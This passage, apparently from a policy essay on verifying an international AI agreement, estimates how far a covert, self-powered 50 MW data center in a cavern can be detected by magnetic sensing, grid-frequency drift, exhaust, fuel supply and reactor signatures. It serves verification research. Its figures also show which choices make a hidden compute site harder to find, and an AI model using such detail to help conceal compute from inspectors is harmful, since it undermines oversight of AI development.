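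Tracing purchases of generating equipment works better for finding a gigawatt site than a 50 MW one. Developers have bought refurbished turbines, truck-mounted generators and engines of the kind that drive cruise ships, and xAI has installed eight converted jet engines (Udinmwen (2026), in *AI data centres are bringing old aircraft engines back to life*). One turbine model on order produces 42 MW and is about the size of a shipping container, so a 50 MW site would need only two. With so many suppliers, a missing pair of turbines would be much harder to notice than a missing shipment of 31,000 chips.

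### What remains of the magnetic field

At a site with no external power feed, the magnetic sources are the generators, the transformers and the short cables between them, which all act as magnetic dipoles at a distance.

The magnetic fields at these sites may still be strong. Large generators often produce power at around 11 kilovolts. At that voltage, 50 MW requires about 2,600 amperes per phase, twelve times the current in the 132-kilovolt feed. The table assumes 100 meters of internal cable in trefoil, with conductors 0.1 meters apart, and 3 meters of generator terminals spaced 0.5 meters apart. The other assumptions are those used earlier for transformers and substations.

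| Source | Field at 1 km | Natural noise only | Line 20 km away | Line 1 km away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long feed, 1 A of net current | 200 pT | 20 km | 5 km | 150 m |
| Long feed, balanced currents | 5 pT | 3.4 km | 1.3 km | 60 m |
| Internal cables | 3 pT | 1.9 km | 980 m | 130 m |
| Generator terminals | 0.7 pT | 1.1 km | 580 m | 80 m |

The internal cables' detection range is close to that of the long feed's balanced currents, and exceeds it near the transmission line. The estimates for the cables are probably high, because installers often put such heavy currents in metal ducts or divide them among several cables whose fields partly cancel. Depth also matters more than it does for a feed. If the cavern is 100 meters down, a range of 130 meters from the cables extends only about 80 meters horizontally at the surface.

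A self-powered site is harder to find mainly because it is a smaller target. In the remote valley, a searcher could detect the internal cables over an area of about 3 square kilometers. With a 20-kilometer feed, the searcher could detect the balanced currents alone over about 24 square kilometers, even allowing for stronger clutter near the transmission line. An aircraft would also cross the feed on many flight lines, but it might pass a self-powered site only once or twice.

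Most of the long-range signal from net current disappears too. If one ampere left the internal wiring and returned through the soil between two earth connections 100 meters apart, it would produce roughly 10 picotesla at 1 kilometer, a twentieth of what the same current produces on a long feed.

Generating its own power can reveal a hidden site, because the frequency of its current differs slightly from the grid's. All the generators on a grid turn in step, so every cable the grid feeds carries current at the same frequency. A generator that is not connected to the grid drifts a few hundredths of a hertz above or below it. A searcher could record the grid's voltage at a wall socket, remove everything that follows that voltage from the magnetic recording, and look for a second signal near 50 hertz.

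In principle, this would bring the range near a transmission line closer to the 1.9 kilometers that natural noise allows, but the searcher would have to remove more than 99.8 percent of the line's field to detect internal cables a kilometer away. This is an inference from how generators work. A hospital or mine running its own generator would produce the same kind of signal.

Training would make the drift worse. The spinning parts of 50 megawatts of generators might store about 150 megajoules. A 10-megawatt swing in load once a second would then vary their frequency over a range of about a quarter of a hertz, which is a lot for a power system. An isolated site therefore needs to smooth its load even more than one on the grid. Batteries can do this, but they take up space. Outsiders counted 720 large battery units in a satellite picture of xAI's Memphis operation, about which the company had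 said little (Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery at its Memphis data center*).

### Gas, hydroelectric and nuclear supply for 50 MW

A site on the grid has to get rid of the 50 MW of heat that its computers and cooling plant produce. Generating the electricity on site adds heat and requires fuel or falling water. The table is based on assumed efficiencies of 35 percent for gas turbines, one third for a reactor, and 90 percent for a hydroelectric plant with an assumed drop of 100 meters.

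| | Gas | Hydroelectric | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply | 340,000 m³ of gas a day | 57 m³ of water a second | About 1 ton of fuel a year |
| Added heat | 93 MW, mostly in exhaust | 6 MW | 100 MW, mostly in cooling water |
| Link to the outside | Pipeline or fuel trucks | River, intake and outflow | Cooling water |
| Main constraint | Fuel supply and exhaust | Suitable river | Access to a reactor |

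Gas is the easiest of the three to buy but the hardest to run unnoticed. The turbines would release more than 100 kilograms of hot exhaust a second, which has to be vented to the open air, and about 700 tons of carbon dioxide a day. Pallone gives potential emissions of 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year for the turbines at Southaven. If these turbines were as dirty, they would emit about 170 tons a year. Thermal cameras have picked out running turbines in the open, but they have not been shown to find a cavern's exhaust among ordinary factory chimneys.

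The need for fuel partly offsets the concealment the builder gained by removing the cable. A gas pipeline is another long buried line that must join a public network, and survey aircraft carrying a transmitter can detect its steel. A pipeline also gives others a chance to intervene. Thomas reports that New Mexico blocked one meant to fuel a 2.45-gigawatt plant for an OpenAI and Oracle data center. Without a pipeline, the builder's turbines would need about 340,000 liters of diesel a day, or eleven large tanker trucks. That traffic would stand out at an abandoned mine but not at a refinery.

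Hydroelectric power needs no fuel and has no exhaust. Engineers often build hydroelectric plants inside mountains, so tunnels and heavy electrical equipment are normal there. But the dam or intake is on the surface, and the plant needs a suitable river. A country has a limited number of places that can supply 50 MW, and most of the good ones probably already have a known power station.

That makes an existing station the harder case. An inspector could compare the water passing through its turbines with the electricity it sends to the grid. A missing 50 MW would be obvious at a 60 MW station, but at a 1,000 MW station it would be 5 percent of the output, which could be within the error of an outsider's estimate of the flow. Looking for the heat might not help much either, because 50 MW would warm a flow of 57 cubic meters a second by only about 0.2 °C.

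A reactor needs very little fuel, so there is no pipeline or regular traffic to follow. But it produces 150 MW of heat, nearly twice as much as the Oak Ridge research reactor that scientists monitored with sound, vibration and magnetic sensors. Those sensors worked from tens to hundreds of meters away, so they could help confirm a suspected reactor but not search a country for one. Reactors also emit antineutrinos, particles that rock cannot stop, but a detector 10 kilometers away would need about 1,000 tons of liquid to detect one or two a day.

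The best protection against a secret reactor is that few organizations can build one. The Tennessee Valley Authority recently received the first US construction permit for a small modular reactor and has not yet decided whether to build it (DiGangi (2026), in *TVA touts $1.7B data center deal under new large-load tariff*). This slow progress reflects licensing and cost, which would matter less to a military program. Scher and Thiergart's example applies to the few states that already make naval reactors, and the objection is serious for them. They include the United States and China, the two countries an AI agreement would most need to bind.

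A builder can also put the generator away from the computers, as xAI did by burning gas in Mississippi and sending the electricity to its computers in Tennessee. A separate power plant keeps the exhaust and fuel traffic away from the cavern, but it requires a cable between the two. The cable would produce the same magnetic field as a grid feed of the same length and voltage, and a private cable might be missing from the utility's maps.

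Finding a generator of any kind would not show what it powers, since mines, refineries and military bases also generate their own power. A declaration rule like the IAEA's 10 MW threshold for Iraq would help here too, provided it covered off-grid power.
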